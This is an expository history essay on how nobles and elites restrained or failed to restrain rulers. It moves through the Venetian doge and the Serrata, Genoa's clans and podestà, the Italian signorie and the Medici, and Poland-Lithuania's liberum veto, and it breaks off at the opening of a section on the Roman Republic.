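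In 1355, months after his election, Doge Marin Falier planned with sailors and men from the state shipyard to kill the leading nobles and make himself prince. Some of the plotters warned noble friends. The Council of Ten called in twenty more nobles to help judge the doge, and within days it had him beheaded in his own palace. Falier had turned to commoners who resented the nobles, but he had no troops who would fight for him once the plot was exposed.

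Francesco Bussone, known as Carmagnola, was more dangerous because he did have an army. He had left the duke of Milan's service for Venice's and won a major victory over Milan in 1427. He then fought slowly, released prisoners and kept in touch with his old employer. The Ten invited him to Venice in 1432, supposedly to discuss the next campaign, and had him arrested, tortured and beheaded. His army did not march on the city to avenge him. Venice paid the soldiers, and the lagoon would have been hard to cross without ships.

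### The nobles close the Great Council

By the 1290s many of the families that had bound the doge were losing seats to newer merchants. A contract called the *colleganza* had helped poor men get started. An investor put up all the capital for a voyage and typically took three quarters of the profit, and the merchant who travelled with the goods kept the rest. Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, sailed to Constantinople on such a contract in 1199. By 1207 he was rich enough to invest in other people's voyages.

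Puga and Trefler collected 8,178 names from the Great Council's surviving lists for 1261 to 1296. In the earliest lists, 21 families held half of the seats. By the mid-1290s, 50 new families held 13% of the seats, and 47 of the original 162 families had none. Even great families fell in rank. The Faliers, the family of the future doge Marin Falier, dropped from sixth place to seventeenth.

Four attempts to restrict membership of the Great Council failed between 1286 and 1296, but one passed in February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the previous four years could return if he got 12 votes in the Council of Forty, which older families controlled, while newcomers faced a much harder test. Further laws tightened the rule until, in 1323, only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could sit.

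Historians call this the *Serrata*, or closure, although the council more than doubled during it, from an average of 415 members to about 950. Puga and Trefler explain the growth as a way to placate people who could have caused trouble. Of the 257 families in the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats in the mid-1290s. Some of those left out resisted. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven associates forced their way into the council chamber, and the nobles executed them that night. Puga and Trefler also treat the revolt of 1310 as a reaction to the closure, but the historian Gerhard Rösch thinks its leaders had personal motives.

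The nobles then took over the most profitable trade, the galley shipments of silk, spices and bullion. In the 1320s the state began auctioning the use of its own galleys to private operators, and only nobles could bid. A law of 1324 forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which kept poorer men out, though the office that enforced it operated only intermittently.

Surviving *colleganza* contracts suggest how far commoners were excluded. Commoners took part in 51% of contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27% from 1310 to 1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342. Because different notaries may have served different customers, Puga and Trefler also checked the contracts one priest drew up before and after 1324. Commoners appear in 7 of his 44 earlier contracts and 1 of his 34 later ones. That fall is smaller, and it rests on only eight contracts involving commoners.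 The galley auctions are better evidence of exclusion because commoners were barred from them outright.

Within the nobility, the gains went to fewer and fewer people. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 men from 17 families held 38% of all galley shares. In 1506 Michiel da Lezze told his son, a galley operator, to join the other operators in forcing down the price of wool in Valencia and then pushing it up in Venice.

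The same nobles therefore ran a cartel and kept the doge in check, and each helped sustain the other. A doge who made himself prince could have decided who got the galleys and the best offices, so even families that disliked each other had a reason to stop him. The closure also made the nobles safer from one another. Before it, about 1.2% of families dropped out of the Great Council each year; after 1323 the rate was about 0.14%. Hereditary seats removed much of the fear of expulsion that drives Acemoglu and colleagues' purge model. Poorer nobles used their seats to get a share of the benefits. In 1367, despite opposition from the richest families, they won a law that required the Great Council's approval for every candidate for a government job.

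### Why did it last?

Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, argue that requiring 25 of the final 41 votes to elect a doge contributed to the republic's stability because, under certain conditions, a threshold of that size yields a single clear winner. But an elaborate procedure was not enough on its own. Genoa adopted its own mixture of lots and votes in 1528, and Molinari, in *Much ado about nothing*, concludes from a simulation that it could not bring harmony to the nobility. Genoa's system was heavily biased in the simulation, so the result doesn't show whether a fairer one would have worked there.

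Shared profits explain why the nobles wanted to protect the system, at least in the fourteenth century, but are a weaker explanation for later centuries. By 1500 a few families dominated the galley trade, and the convoys stopped later in the sixteenth century, yet the doge remained bound for more than two hundred years after that. Government jobs and estates on the mainland probably gave the nobles new reasons to keep him bound.

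Geography helped by keeping private armies out of the city. The lagoon had little farmland, so Venice did not have lords with castles and armed tenants, and the water made a large garrison unnecessary. Venetian nobles therefore had much less to fight with than English barons, but so did the doge compared with an English king. Early doges had founded dynasties in the same lagoon, however, so geography alone cannot explain why later doges couldn't. By then, trade had made many families rich enough to resist a doge, and they had built councils through which they could act together.

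Outside threats sometimes drew the nobles together or made them share power. In 1381, after a war in which the Genoese nearly took the city, the Great Council admitted thirty new families as a reward for their help. But the limits on the doge remained even when threats passed, and other Italian cities with dangerous neighbours ended up under princes. In 1797 Napoleon's army reached the edge of the lagoon and demanded a new government. The Great Council voted to dissolve itself, and the last doge, Ludovico Manin, stepped down.

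## Why did self-governing Italian cities fall under single families?

Around 1200 most large cities in northern and central Italy governed themselves, as Venice did. By 1400 single families ruled many of them, including Milan, Ferrara and Mantua. These cities had plenty of rich men with soldiers and fortified houses. Together these men could have stopped anyone from making himself prince, but they often feared each other more than they feared a lord.

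### Two clans in Genoa

Genoa became a self-governing commune shortly after 1096, when its people formed a sworn association led by elected officials called consuls. The economic historian Avner Greif described its politics in 1998 and, in more detail, in a later chapter, *Building a State*. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had the ships and men that a large expedition needed. Foreign rulers gave ports, legal rights and lower customs duties to cities whose fleets they feared or wanted as allies, so the clans could have made Genoa rich by working together.

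Greif argues that Genoa's clans held back from acquiring privileges because each new one gave them more reason to seize the city. A clan that took control would get all the income from the city's privileges, so each clan would have to spend more on towers and armed followers to deter the other. Genoa was peaceful from 1099 to 1154 but acquired few privileges. Pisa had at most 60% of Genoa's population and acquired far more, from Byzantium to Spain. A single clan held 65% of Pisa's known leadership posts until 1153 and faced no rival of equal strength. The comparison covers only two cities, but it fits the theory well.

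In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa marched into Italy, and the two Genoese clans served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years. While he was a threat, neither clan had much to gain from seizing the city. Within eight years Genoa had privileges in all the main Mediterranean trading centres. Barbarossa's threat faded in 1164, and the clans went to war over the privileges they had won.

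### A hired outsider

The fighting continued on and off until 1194, when Barbarossa's son Henry VI wanted Genoese ships for an invasion of Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to take part and threatened to set up a rival commune. Henry's agent suggested that the city accept a *podestà*. Many Italian cities hired one of these salaried outsiders, usually for a year, to command their soldiers, judge disputes and run the administration.

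Some historians see the podestà as a mere administrator, and others think he imposed peace by force. Greif objects that an administrator could not have stopped the clans from fighting, while a man strong enough to defeat them could have kept the city for himself. He argues that the podestà was strong enough to decide a fight between two clans but too weak to win one alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sole control of Genoa is worth 100 to a clan, a peaceful half share is worth 50, and an attacker loses 3 whether or not it wins. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength in the fight. One clan has a strength of 12 and the other has 10. If the stronger clan attacks, it has a 55% chance of winning, so attacking is worth about 52 after the loss of 3, and it attacks. If a podestà with a strength of 4 helps whichever clan is attacked, the stronger clan's chance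 of winning an attack falls to 46%. Attacking is then worth only about 43, so the clan does better by keeping the peace.

The attacking clan could try to bribe the podestà. But with a strength of 4, he couldn't make the clan keep its promises after it won, so it would pay him no more than the cost of fighting him, say 2. If his salary is 5, fighting beside the victims gives him a 54% chance of keeping it, which is worth 2.7, so he refuses the bribe. If the victims don't fight, his chance drops to 25%, which is worth less than the bribe, so he accepts. The victims fight because they know he would otherwise take the bribe.

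The arrangement works only while the clans are fairly equal. If the stronger clan grew from 12 to 20, it would gain by attacking even with the podestà against it.

Genoa's rules kept the podestà from forming local ties. He and his close relatives could not marry, trade, buy property or socialise there. He moved his lodgings from quarter to quarter because each clan dominated its own part of the city. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, then leave with his soldiers and stay away for several years.

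No podestà ever tried to seize Genoa. The city's long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3% a year over the previous three decades. By 1314, this trade was more than 46 times its 1160 level.

The podestà may not deserve all the credit for this. Rao (2026), in *Signorie in the Light of 21st-Century Historiography*, records that members of the Spinola and Doria families served from 1270 to 1291 as captains of the commune and people, an office for powerful local leaders. Genoa crushed Pisa's fleet in 1284, while they held office. So for part of the city's golden age, two of its strongest families openly shared power, an arrangement the podestà was supposed to make unnecessary.

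He also did nothing to disarm the clans. They kept their towers and followers, carried on vendettas, and asked the pope for private churches because public ones were too dangerous. Families outside the old clans grew rich and formed armed factions of their own. The system broke down in 1339, and Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next two centuries.

Genoa's creditors restrained its rulers better than its clans did. After losing to Venice in 1381, the city could not repay its debts and handed over many of its taxes to the lenders, who organised themselves as the Bank of San Giorgio. Machiavelli observed that anyone who took power in Genoa had to respect the bank's rights, because it had arms, money and influence. This elite check protected lenders even when nobody could keep order in the streets.

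### From captain to lord in Ferrara and Milan

Other cities were less careful about fixed terms. Rao finds that the earliest lords often held an existing office, such as podestà or captain of the people, for several years in a row. Historians call rule by one lord a *signoria*. By the end of the thirteenth century, the men who established one were nearly always faction leaders.

The Este and Torelli families fought in Ferrara for decades, until the Este and their allies, including Venice, captured the city in 1240. When Azzo d'Este died in 1264, an assembly made his young grandson Obizzo perpetual lord. The Este had *arbitrium*, the power to set aside the commune's laws, which other cities might grant only in an emergency. A local chronicler complained that the new lord had more power than God, because God cannot act unjustly. Obizzo's sons succeeded him, and the family kept Ferrara until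 1598, apart from a break in the early fourteenth century.

The Visconti took much longer to gain power in Milan. The rival della Torre family led the *popolo* (the organised non-nobles), while Archbishop Ottone Visconti led the nobles they had exiled. Ottone won a battle at Desio in 1277 and entered the city. Ten years later his great-nephew Matteo became captain of the people. When Milan renewed the office in 1295, Matteo had to swear to respect the statutes of the commune and the people.

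The della Torre drove Matteo out in 1302. He came back with the help of another German king, Henry VII, who made him imperial vicar in 1311. The city's council made his grandson Azzone lord for life in 1330 and declared the lordship hereditary in 1349. In 1395 Gian Galeazzo Visconti bought the title of duke.

Matteo's oath of 1295 resembled the one Venetian doges took, but Milan had far fewer people who could enforce it. The families with the best reason to resist the Visconti were in exile, and those who remained owed much of their position to the victory of 1277. As in the purge model, each expulsion left fewer people to resist the next step. Venice's nobles did not have to choose between two armed factions.

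### When and where communes fell

Maire Vigueur (2013) concludes in *Signorie cittadine nell'Italia comunale* that most communal cities lived under a dominant man or family at some time between the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries. RESCI, an online register of these lordships, shows that they were common in central Italy as well as the north. Rao dates the main change to the 1330s, when many lords stopped working through the commune's offices, took emergency powers and founded dynasties. Romeo Pepoli had dominated Bologna without any formal title, but in 1337 his son Taddeo became the city's perpetual "conservator and governor".

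Another dataset seems to put the fall much later. *Historical social contracts and their legacy* (Buonanno, Cervellati and colleagues, 2022) maps who ruled every part of Italy in each year from 1000 to 1800. The number of communal republics, a group that excludes Venice, Genoa and Pisa, peaked in the twelfth century but did not drop sharply until the early fifteenth. The two dates mark different events, because a republic can disappear from a map when a neighbour conquers it, and a lord can control a city for years while it still looks like a republic. Cox and colleagues use data on 145 Italian towns to explain why communes began, rather than why they fell, and link their beginnings to nearby wars and opportunities for trade.

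The most useful result on elite checks is that communal republics lasted longer if power changed hands more often among their chief administrators in the early years. Buonanno and colleagues measured turnover by how often the same surnames recurred. Rotation may have stopped any one family from entrenching itself in power. But a city whose families already trusted each other would also have found it easier to rotate offices, so rotation may be more a sign of stability than a cause of it.

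### Did citizens want lords?

An old explanation for the signorie is that people were tired of street fighting and accepted a lord because he ended it. The lords encouraged this view. Taddeo Pepoli, for example, called himself a keeper of peace and justice. A lord who had exiled his rivals could stop most of the fighting inside the city walls, though the exiles often made war from outside.

Rao presents better evidence for a related claim, that many early lords had real support among merchants and artisans. Ordinary citizens sometimes had more to fear from several armed families than from one. In Pavia, Manfredo Beccaria headed the organisations of the people, the merchants and the notaries in the 1280s and 1290s, and the guilds backed him against the nobles. His family's ties to the people weakened from the 1340s, once it ruled more like other dynasties.

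Citizens could also change their minds. In 1342 Florence was in financial trouble and had just lost a war over Lucca. It made a French nobleman, Walter of Brienne, lord for life, but drove him out less than a year later. The Milanese restored their republic when the last Visconti duke died in 1447. Its leaders quarrelled while the mercenary captain Francesco Sforza blockaded the city, and in 1450 the hungry citizens let him in as duke. They still wanted to govern themselves, but they could not defend or feed the republic.

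### How the Medici won Florence

After Walter, Florence took great care to stop anyone from becoming its lord. Its highest council, the Signoria, had nine members who served for only two months. Officials chose them by drawing the names of approved citizens from bags. In 1433 a group of leading families under Rinaldo degli Albizzi had the banker Cosimo de' Medici exiled. A year later the draw produced a Signoria that favoured Cosimo, and on 26 September 1434 Albizzi called his allies to bring armed men and seize the government.

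The two sides were very alike. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) found that the median family on each side had about 21,000 florins. They used the historian Dale Kent's account of the conflict to code nine kinds of tie among 92 elite families, including marriages, business partnerships, bank jobs, loans and friendships.

The Medici were at the center of their network, and their followers had few links to each other. The Medici married into old, rich families from other parts of the city, but did business mainly with newer families near their own home. The old families looked down on the new ones and rarely met them. A typical family that married into the Medici had marriage ties to only two other families in the data, while typical in-laws of leading rivals had between four and seven. Any followers who wanted to act against the Medici would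 have had to find each other through the Medici.

Cosimo's opponents had the reverse problem. They were closely connected by marriage, but several families had an equal claim to lead. When Albizzi called them out, only some came. They looked around to see who else was there, talked it over and began to drift away. Palla Strozzi, one of the richest men in Florence, did not bring the troops that Albizzi wanted. The Medici's followers turned out quickly, although Cosimo was in Venice. (Padgett and Ansell print the year of this showdown as 1433, but it took place in 1434.)

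Talking to each other should make it easier for barons to resist together, but it may not be enough. Albizzi's allies had many ways to talk but no agreed signal for when to act. Magna Carta's committee of twenty-five at least had a rule for reaching a decision.

The wheel may be partly a product of the sources. Kent identified Medici supporters mainly from letters to and from the Medici, which favours people with direct ties to the family, and identified their opponents from lists of those exiled after the Medici won. Albizzi was also at a disadvantage because he was attacking the lawful government, and because Pope Eugenius IV, who was living in Florence, urged him to lay down his arms.

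### Ruling a republic without a title

After Cosimo came home, his side exiled dozens of opponents, including Strozzi, whose hesitation had helped save Cosimo. Cosimo held no lasting public office, and the Signoria continued to change every two months. But special commissions with emergency powers let a few trusted officials, the *accoppiatori*, decide whose names went into the bags. If they put in only a few names, it hardly mattered which ones were drawn. Venice's lots were harder to rig this way because they began with the Great Council rather than a chosen list.

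The regime also used taxes against its opponents. Assessors could use their own judgment about what a man owed, and the historian Francesco Guicciardini later wrote that Cosimo used taxes where other rulers used daggers. Giannozzo Manetti, a scholar and merchant, left Florence in 1453 after years of crushing assessments. Friends of the regime could expect lighter taxes and a turn in office.

Some of those friends tried to restore the old limits after Cosimo died in 1464. They brought back the ordinary draw for the Signoria, and in 1466 about 400 citizens signed an oath to defend free government. The oath was very close to the public rule in Weingast's model. Cosimo's son Piero responded by gathering armed men, with help from Milan. He also bribed Luca Pitti, the most prominent dissident, with promises that included a marriage alliance. The oath did not stop Pitti from accepting, and Piero's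 supporters exiled most of the other leaders.

In 1478 members of the Pazzi family and their allies murdered Piero's younger son, Giuliano, in the cathedral and wounded his elder son, Lorenzo. Two years later Lorenzo's supporters created the Council of Seventy, which chose the Signoria and named the committees that ran foreign policy and finance. The council was meant to serve for five years, but the regime kept renewing it. It gave leading families, mainly those Lorenzo trusted, a larger part in government.

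### Expulsion, two returns and a duchy

In 1494 Charles VIII of France invaded Italy, and Lorenzo's son Piero surrendered several fortresses to him without permission. The Signoria shut Piero out of its palace, crowds turned on him, and he fled. Florence then created a Great Council modelled on Venice's. More than 3,000 citizens were eligible to sit on it.

The Medici needed foreign armies to regain Florence. In 1512 Spanish troops sacked nearby Prato, and the frightened Florentines let the family back in. They expelled it again in 1527, after an imperial army sacked Rome and left the Medici pope, Clement VII, powerless. Clement then made peace with the emperor, whose army besieged Florence for ten months until the city surrendered in 1530. Epstein argues that the success of Italian city-states in general depended crucially on things outside their control. That seems right for Florence in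 these years, since foreign armies twice restored a family that its citizens had expelled.

A new constitution abolished Florence's Signoria in 1532 and made Alessandro de' Medici duke. When a cousin murdered him in 1537, leading citizens, including Guicciardini, chose another Medici, the seventeen-year-old Cosimo, and tried to limit his powers. They expected to govern through him, but within a few years he had pushed them aside. His descendants ruled until 1737.

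## How did a veto for every deputy paralyse Poland-Lithuania?

The nobles of Poland-Lithuania took more care than Florence's leading citizens when they chose a ruler. From 1573 they elected every king and made him swear to a list of limits first, and no king escaped those limits for long. But the nobles also came to let any one member of their parliament, the Sejm, cancel everything it had decided. By the mid-eighteenth century the country could hardly pass a law.

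### The terms a king had to accept

The nobles called their constitution Golden Liberty. They made up about a tenth of the population, according to *Economic Consequences of State Failure* (Malinowski, 2019), and all had the same legal rights, from men with a single farm to the great landowners known as magnates. In 1374 they won a promise that the king would not levy new taxes without their consent. In 1505 a law called *Nihil novi* ("nothing new") extended this to legislation. A new law needed the agreement of the king, the Senate, whose members he appointed, and the deputies, whom the nobles elected at local assemblies called *sejmiks*. Unlike many western kings, the Polish king couldn't bypass parliament, the Sejm, by ruling through decrees.

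When the last king of the old dynasty died without a son in 1572, the nobles made the throne elective. Any noble could come and vote, and the winner could be a foreigner. Each new king accepted a fixed set of rules, the Henrician Articles of 1573, named after the first man elected, Henry of Valois. The king had to call the Sejm at least every two years and let a group of senators supervise him, and he could not try to choose his successor. He also swore to the *pacta conventa*, a list of promises specific to him, such as building a fleet. If he broke the terms, the nobles no longer owed him obedience.

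Henry left for France in 1574 to inherit its throne. When he missed the deadline to return, the nobles declared his Polish throne vacant and elected somebody else.

Two later kings tried to change the terms and met armed resistance. Sigismund III's plans to strengthen the Crown provoked a rebellion in 1606. He beat the rebels in battle but dropped the plans. John II Casimir wanted the nobles to elect his successor during his lifetime, which many of them saw as a step back towards a hereditary monarchy. Jerzy Lubomirski, a magnate who had commanded part of the army, rebelled and defeated the royal forces in 1666. The king gave up his plan and abdicated two years later.

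Golden Liberty restrained kings mainly through elections, control of taxes and the threat of rebellion. The veto for every deputy came late and added little restraint.

### How one deputy could end a session

The Sejm had long tried to decide by general agreement. Deputies carried instructions from their sejmiks, so outvoting one deputy meant overruling the nobles of a whole district. When a deputy dissented, the others usually persuaded or bullied him into giving way, or dropped the one law he disliked.

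In March 1652, during a Cossack uprising, the Sejm reached its legal time limit with its business unfinished. Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Lithuania, refused to agree to an extension and left. The other deputies accepted that one refusal was enough. Because the Sejm's laws took effect only when the king approved them all together at the end, the whole session produced no laws. Some historians suspect that Siciński acted for the magnate Janusz Radziwiłł, but there is no evidence for it.

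Siciński had objected only to extending a session. In 1669 another deputy stopped a Sejm before its term was over, and in 1688 a Sejm broke up before it had elected a speaker. This right to end a session and void its laws is called the *liberum veto*, or free veto.

| King | Reign | Sessions | Sessions that passed laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| John III Sobieski | 1674–1696 | 12 | 6 |
| Augustus II | 1697–1733 | 18 | 8 |
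| Augustus III | 1733–1763 | 14 | 1 |

The first row comes from *Proces legislacyjny na sejmach w czasach Jana III Sobieskiego (1674–1696)*, a study of lawmaking under Sobieski, which dates the Sejm's paralysis to the 1690s. The second row is the historian Piotr Wandycz's count. The numbers for Augustus III come from Perłakowski's session-by-session account (2021) in *Between Liberty and Crisis* and exclude the special assemblies that met to arrange his election. His one successful Sejm, in 1736, made peace after a civil war over the throne.

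Some sessions failed without a formal veto. In 1746 the opposition dragged out the debates until the last day and then refused to let the Sejm continue by candlelight.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

A rule of unanimity becomes very fragile in a large assembly. Suppose that the Sejm has 170 deputies and that each has a 1% chance, independently of the others, of being bribed or aggrieved enough to stop it. The session survives only if none of them does, and the probability of that is

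0.99¹⁷⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

Such a Sejm would contain 1.7 disruptive deputies on average. They would be outvoted under majority rule, but if decisions had to be unanimous, they would wreck more than four sessions in five.

A small increase in the number of disruptive deputies can also make most sessions fail. Half of all sessions succeeded under Sobieski, which would require each deputy to have about a 0.4% chance of stopping the Sejm. Only one in fourteen succeeded under Augustus III, which would require a chance of about 1.5%. The average number of disruptive deputies per session would rise only from 0.7 to 2.6.

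Deputies belonged to factions rather than acting independently, which can make a session of the Sejm more likely to survive than the calculation suggests. If a faction sends 17 disruptive deputies to one session in ten and none to the rest, the average chance that a deputy is disruptive is still 1%, but nine sessions in ten survive. Poland-Lithuania got little benefit from this because, at almost every session, some faction had a reason to break it up.

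The rule also made disruption cheap. A foreign envoy needed to bribe only one deputy, and could choose whoever asked the least. Under majority rule, he would have needed 85 to block a law. The king had the much harder task of keeping all 170 content. In Venice, by contrast, a briber had to win over most of the Great Council to be confident of choosing the doge.

### Who broke up the Sejm?

Malinowski repeats an estimate that 28 sessions ended early between 1697 and 1763, and that Russia was responsible for eleven, and Prussia and France for seven each. The total is higher than the table implies, probably because historians disagree about what counts as a session, and it is harder to establish who caused a session to fail than that it failed. But Perłakowski also describes foreign envoys at work in session after session. Russia and Prussia disrupted the Sejm of winter 1719–1720 to keep Poland-Lithuania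 out of an anti-Russian alliance, by winning over the *hetmans*, the army's commanders, who were angry about losing some of their powers. By the early 1730s French diplomats were working on the principle that every Sejm should fail as long as a Saxon king held the throne.

Foreign envoys didn't always succeed. In 1724 Augustus II reached an agreement with the hetmans and saved the session from a Russian plan to break it up. Two years later the Russian and Prussian envoys failed to cooperate, and the Sejm passed an important reform of the high courts.

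Other sessions failed because of quarrels within the country. Kazimierz Pac broke up the Sejm of 1701–1702 after the king passed him over for a court office. In 1754 the Czartoryski family ended a session because they feared the Sejm would cancel a division of estates from which they had profited.

The worst failures were over the army. The Sejm of 1736 had set up a commission to plan a larger army, and the next five Sejms, from 1738 to 1748, were supposed to find the soldiers and the money. All five ended without passing anything. For most of this period the court and the Czartoryskis supported reform, while the rival Potocki family opposed it. Perłakowski thinks Russian hostility was probably the greater obstacle.

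### Why nobles kept a rule that hurt them

The Czartoryskis later lost the king's favour and began disrupting sessions themselves. Stanisław Poniatowski, whose mother was a Czartoryski, broke up the Sejm of 1762 and became king two years later. Each faction wanted the Sejm to work when it was close to the court, but preferred a paralysed Sejm to one its rivals controlled. Levinson points out that a faction in power may want protection for when it is out of power. This motive is usually seen as a reason constitutions last, and in Poland-Lithuania it helped preserve the veto, the most damaging part of the constitution.

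This hurt the nobles as a group. Most of them lived by selling grain, and Malinowski finds that the grain market worked better when the Sejm was functioning. He collected rye prices from six cities, including Gdańsk, Warsaw and Kraków, for 1505 to 1772. If rye is cheap to move between two cities, merchants will buy it in the cheaper city and sell it in the more expensive one until the prices are close, so a large price gap suggests that trade is expensive. He compared the gaps with the number of days the Sejm spent in successful sessions, using four German cities as a control group.

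Each extra day of a successful session was associated with a fall of about 0.7% in price gaps between Polish cities the next year. There was no such fall between the German cities. Malinowski estimates that a typical successful session of 50 days reduced the cost of trade by about 35%, probably because the Sejm set uniform taxes and told districts to use the same units of measurement. When a session failed, the king had to ask each sejmik for taxes separately, and landowners found it easier to charge illegal tolls.

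The size of the effect is hard to believe. The Sejm ordered standard measures again and again, which suggests that many districts ignored it. Sessions may also have tended to succeed in calm years, when trade was easier anyway. Malinowski controls for war deaths and finds a similar result in peacetime years alone, but there could still have been feuding at home in those years. He also finds that vetoes were unrelated to rye prices and became more common towards the end of a king's reign, when nobles were worried about the succession. That makes it less likely that bad markets caused the vetoes.

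A weak Sejm harmed some people more than others. Magnates dominated many sejmiks, so they gained local power whenever the Sejm failed, and some used that power to tighten serfdom on their estates.

### Did unanimity keep the religious peace?

The best case for the veto is that it protected religious peace. Poland-Lithuania had Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant nobles. In 1573, months after Catholics massacred thousands of Protestants in France, these nobles swore in the Warsaw Confederation to keep the peace among themselves. Roháč (2008), in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, argues that the main effect of unanimity was to protect this settlement, because no religious majority could use the Sejm against a minority. He thinks this remained a good reason for the rule even after 1652, though not in matters of defence.

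This argument fits the older habit of seeking agreement better than the veto that followed it. The nobles made their religious peace, the Warsaw Confederation, almost eighty years before Siciński's refusal, and they had other reasons to keep it. Augustyniak notes in *Non de Fide, Sed de Securitate Pacis* that Protestants in the 1630s valued the Confederation more as a guarantee of the nobility's privileges than as an edict of toleration. Toleration then shrank while the veto was at its strongest. In 1658 the Sejm ordered the Polish Brethren, Protestants who rejected the Trinity, to convert or leave the country.

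One piece of evidence does favour Roháč. The Sejm of 1717 passed laws against religious dissenters among the nobles, and it met under an arrangement designed to avoid the veto. Religious division was still an issue in April 1791, when the deputy Ludwik Gutakowski told the Sejm that the country had suffered many disasters since it forgot its old promise of religious peace. *Czynniki wyznaniowe w rozbiorach Rzeczypospolitej* (Butterwick 2024), an article on religion and the fall of the state, opens with his speech.

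### Confederations that decided by majority

Nobles who wanted to act without unanimity could form a confederation, a sworn and usually armed league that decided by majority. By custom, this was a lawful way to resist a king or replace a government that had stopped working. If the members of a Sejm formed one, nobody could veto their decisions. In 1696 a deputy broke up the Sejm called to arrange a royal election, and the others revived it almost at once as a confederation.

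A confederation could also discipline a king far better than a veto could. Augustus II, who also ruled Saxony, kept Saxon troops in Poland and wanted more power in the country. In 1715 nobles formed the Tarnogród Confederation and fought the troops. After months of negotiation the two sides settled, and the so-called Silent Sejm approved the terms in one day, 1 February 1717. The settlement gave the army a permanent budget and reduced the powers of the hetmans and sejmiks. Many histories say that Russian soldiers surrounded the building and Russia dictated the terms. Perłakowski rejects this, because the Poles had shut the Russian envoy out of the final talks. He regards the settlement as a genuine compromise and the most important reform of the Saxon period.

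Confederations were a poor substitute for a working parliament. A country that has to form an armed league to pass a budget can't do so every year, and rivals could form leagues of their own. In 1703 the Sejm voted for an army of almost 50,000 after excluding several deputies from Greater Poland, a western region. Nobles from that region responded by forming a confederation that rejected all the Sejm's decisions.

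### The constitution of 1791 and the end of the state

In 1764 the Czartoryskis formed a confederation with Russian support to make Poniatowski king. Andrzej Zamoyski, a future chancellor, urged the Sejm to replace the veto with majority voting, and it did so for most taxes and economic matters. Russia had wanted a friendly king but not a strong one. Zielińska's *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* describes Russia, helped by Prussia, as the veto's guardian, anxious to keep the Sejm from achieving anything. The two powers stopped further reform in 1766, and in 1768 Russia made the veto part of a set of permanent laws that it guaranteed.

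Nobles who resented this fought the Russians for four years and lost. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of the country. They wanted the Sejm to approve the loss, which a single deputy could have vetoed. So their supporters formed a confederation, which let the Sejm approve the first partition by majority.

The reformers got another chance in 1788, when Russia was busy fighting the Ottomans. They too met as a confederation, so that nobody could veto their work. On 3 May 1791, with many opponents still away for Easter and royal guards around the castle, they adopted a new constitution. Only 182 members were there, perhaps a third of those entitled to attend. The constitution abolished the veto and confederations, made majority voting the rule and replaced elected kings with a hereditary dynasty.

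The constitution lasted little more than a year. A few magnates formed a confederation to restore the old liberties and asked Catherine II of Russia for help. She sent about 100,000 soldiers in 1792. Russia and Prussia took more land in 1793, again with the approval of a confederated Sejm. After a failed uprising, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the rest in 1795.

### Was the veto to blame?

Poland-Lithuania had serious problems before the veto could have caused them. Wars with Cossacks, Russians and Swedes between 1648 and 1667 killed or drove away perhaps a quarter of the population. The Crown had depended on temporary taxes since the Middle Ages, and by Malinowski's figures its revenue was already falling behind other states' after the sixteenth century. Magnates with private soldiers and control of the sejmiks would have been difficult to govern under any voting rule. Their rivalries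 kept the Lithuanian commission on army reform from making progress in the 1730s, without anyone needing to break up a Sejm.

Poland-Lithuania's neighbours could also use force when a veto wasn't enough. In 1733 most of the assembled nobles elected Stanisław Leszczyński king, but a Russian army of 60,000 put Augustus III on the throne instead. In 1792 Russia invaded the country, which had just abolished the veto. Roháč has good reason to doubt that the veto alone destroyed the state.

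The veto did much to stop the country from recovering. The sessions of 1717, 1764 and 1788–1792 passed major reforms once their members could avoid the veto, whereas the five Sejms from 1738 to 1748 failed to enlarge the army even with the support of the court and a leading family. The budget of 1717 paid for about 24,000 soldiers at most. Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000 by 1740.

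Some nobles thought this weakness protected the country. *It is by unrule that Poland stands* (2008) takes its title from a saying of the time, which partly meant that no neighbour would attack a country too weak to threaten it. For decades Russia did prefer to control the whole of a weak Poland-Lithuania and leave its borders alone, but the nobles had no way to hold Russia to that preference. The reformers did not begin to build a larger army until 1788, less than four years before the invasion, and Prussia had taken almost three decades to double its own.

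## Why did Rome's senators lose control once armies followed their generals?

Poland-Lithuania's nobles kept their army too small to defend the country, whereas the leading families of the Roman Republic had armies that conquered most of the Mediterranean. For centuries Roman generals gave up command when told to, but in 88 BC the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla refused and led his army into Rome. Within sixty years one man commanded all the armies, and the Senate could not dismiss him.

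### How office-holders checked each other

Roman voters elected two consuls each year to lead the government and command the armies, and either consul could block the other. Any of the ten tribunes, whose job was to protect ordinary citizens, could veto a law or a decree of the Senate. A consul was hard to prosecute in office, but he became a private citizen when his term ended and could then face a court.

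The Senate, a council of about 300 men, most of whom had held office, controlled public money. A general could give his troops almost any order, but he relied on the Senate for their grain, clothing and pay. When his year was up, the senators decided whether to extend his command or replace him. They also decided whether he deserved a triumph, the victory procession that ambitious Romans wanted more than almost anything.

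Senators enforced these limits because they were competing for the same honours. In much of the second century BC, six men a year became praetors, the rank below consul, so at least two thirds of them could never become consul. Anyone who held the consulship twice took another man's place. A younger man could also make his name by ruining a successful general in court. In the 180s BC, rivals of Scipio Africanus, who had beaten Hannibal, demanded that he and his brother account for money from a defeated king. Scipio left Rome for his country estate and died there.

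The tribunes' vetoes were weaker than they looked. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed sharing out public land that the rich had occupied, and another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed it. Gracchus had the voters remove Octavius from office. A group of senators and their followers later killed Gracchus. Appian, in his second-century AD history *Civil Wars*, treats this as the first of the killings that led to civil war. A tribune's veto also had no force more than a mile outside the city, which mattered little as long as generals came home without their armies.

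### Poor soldiers and their generals

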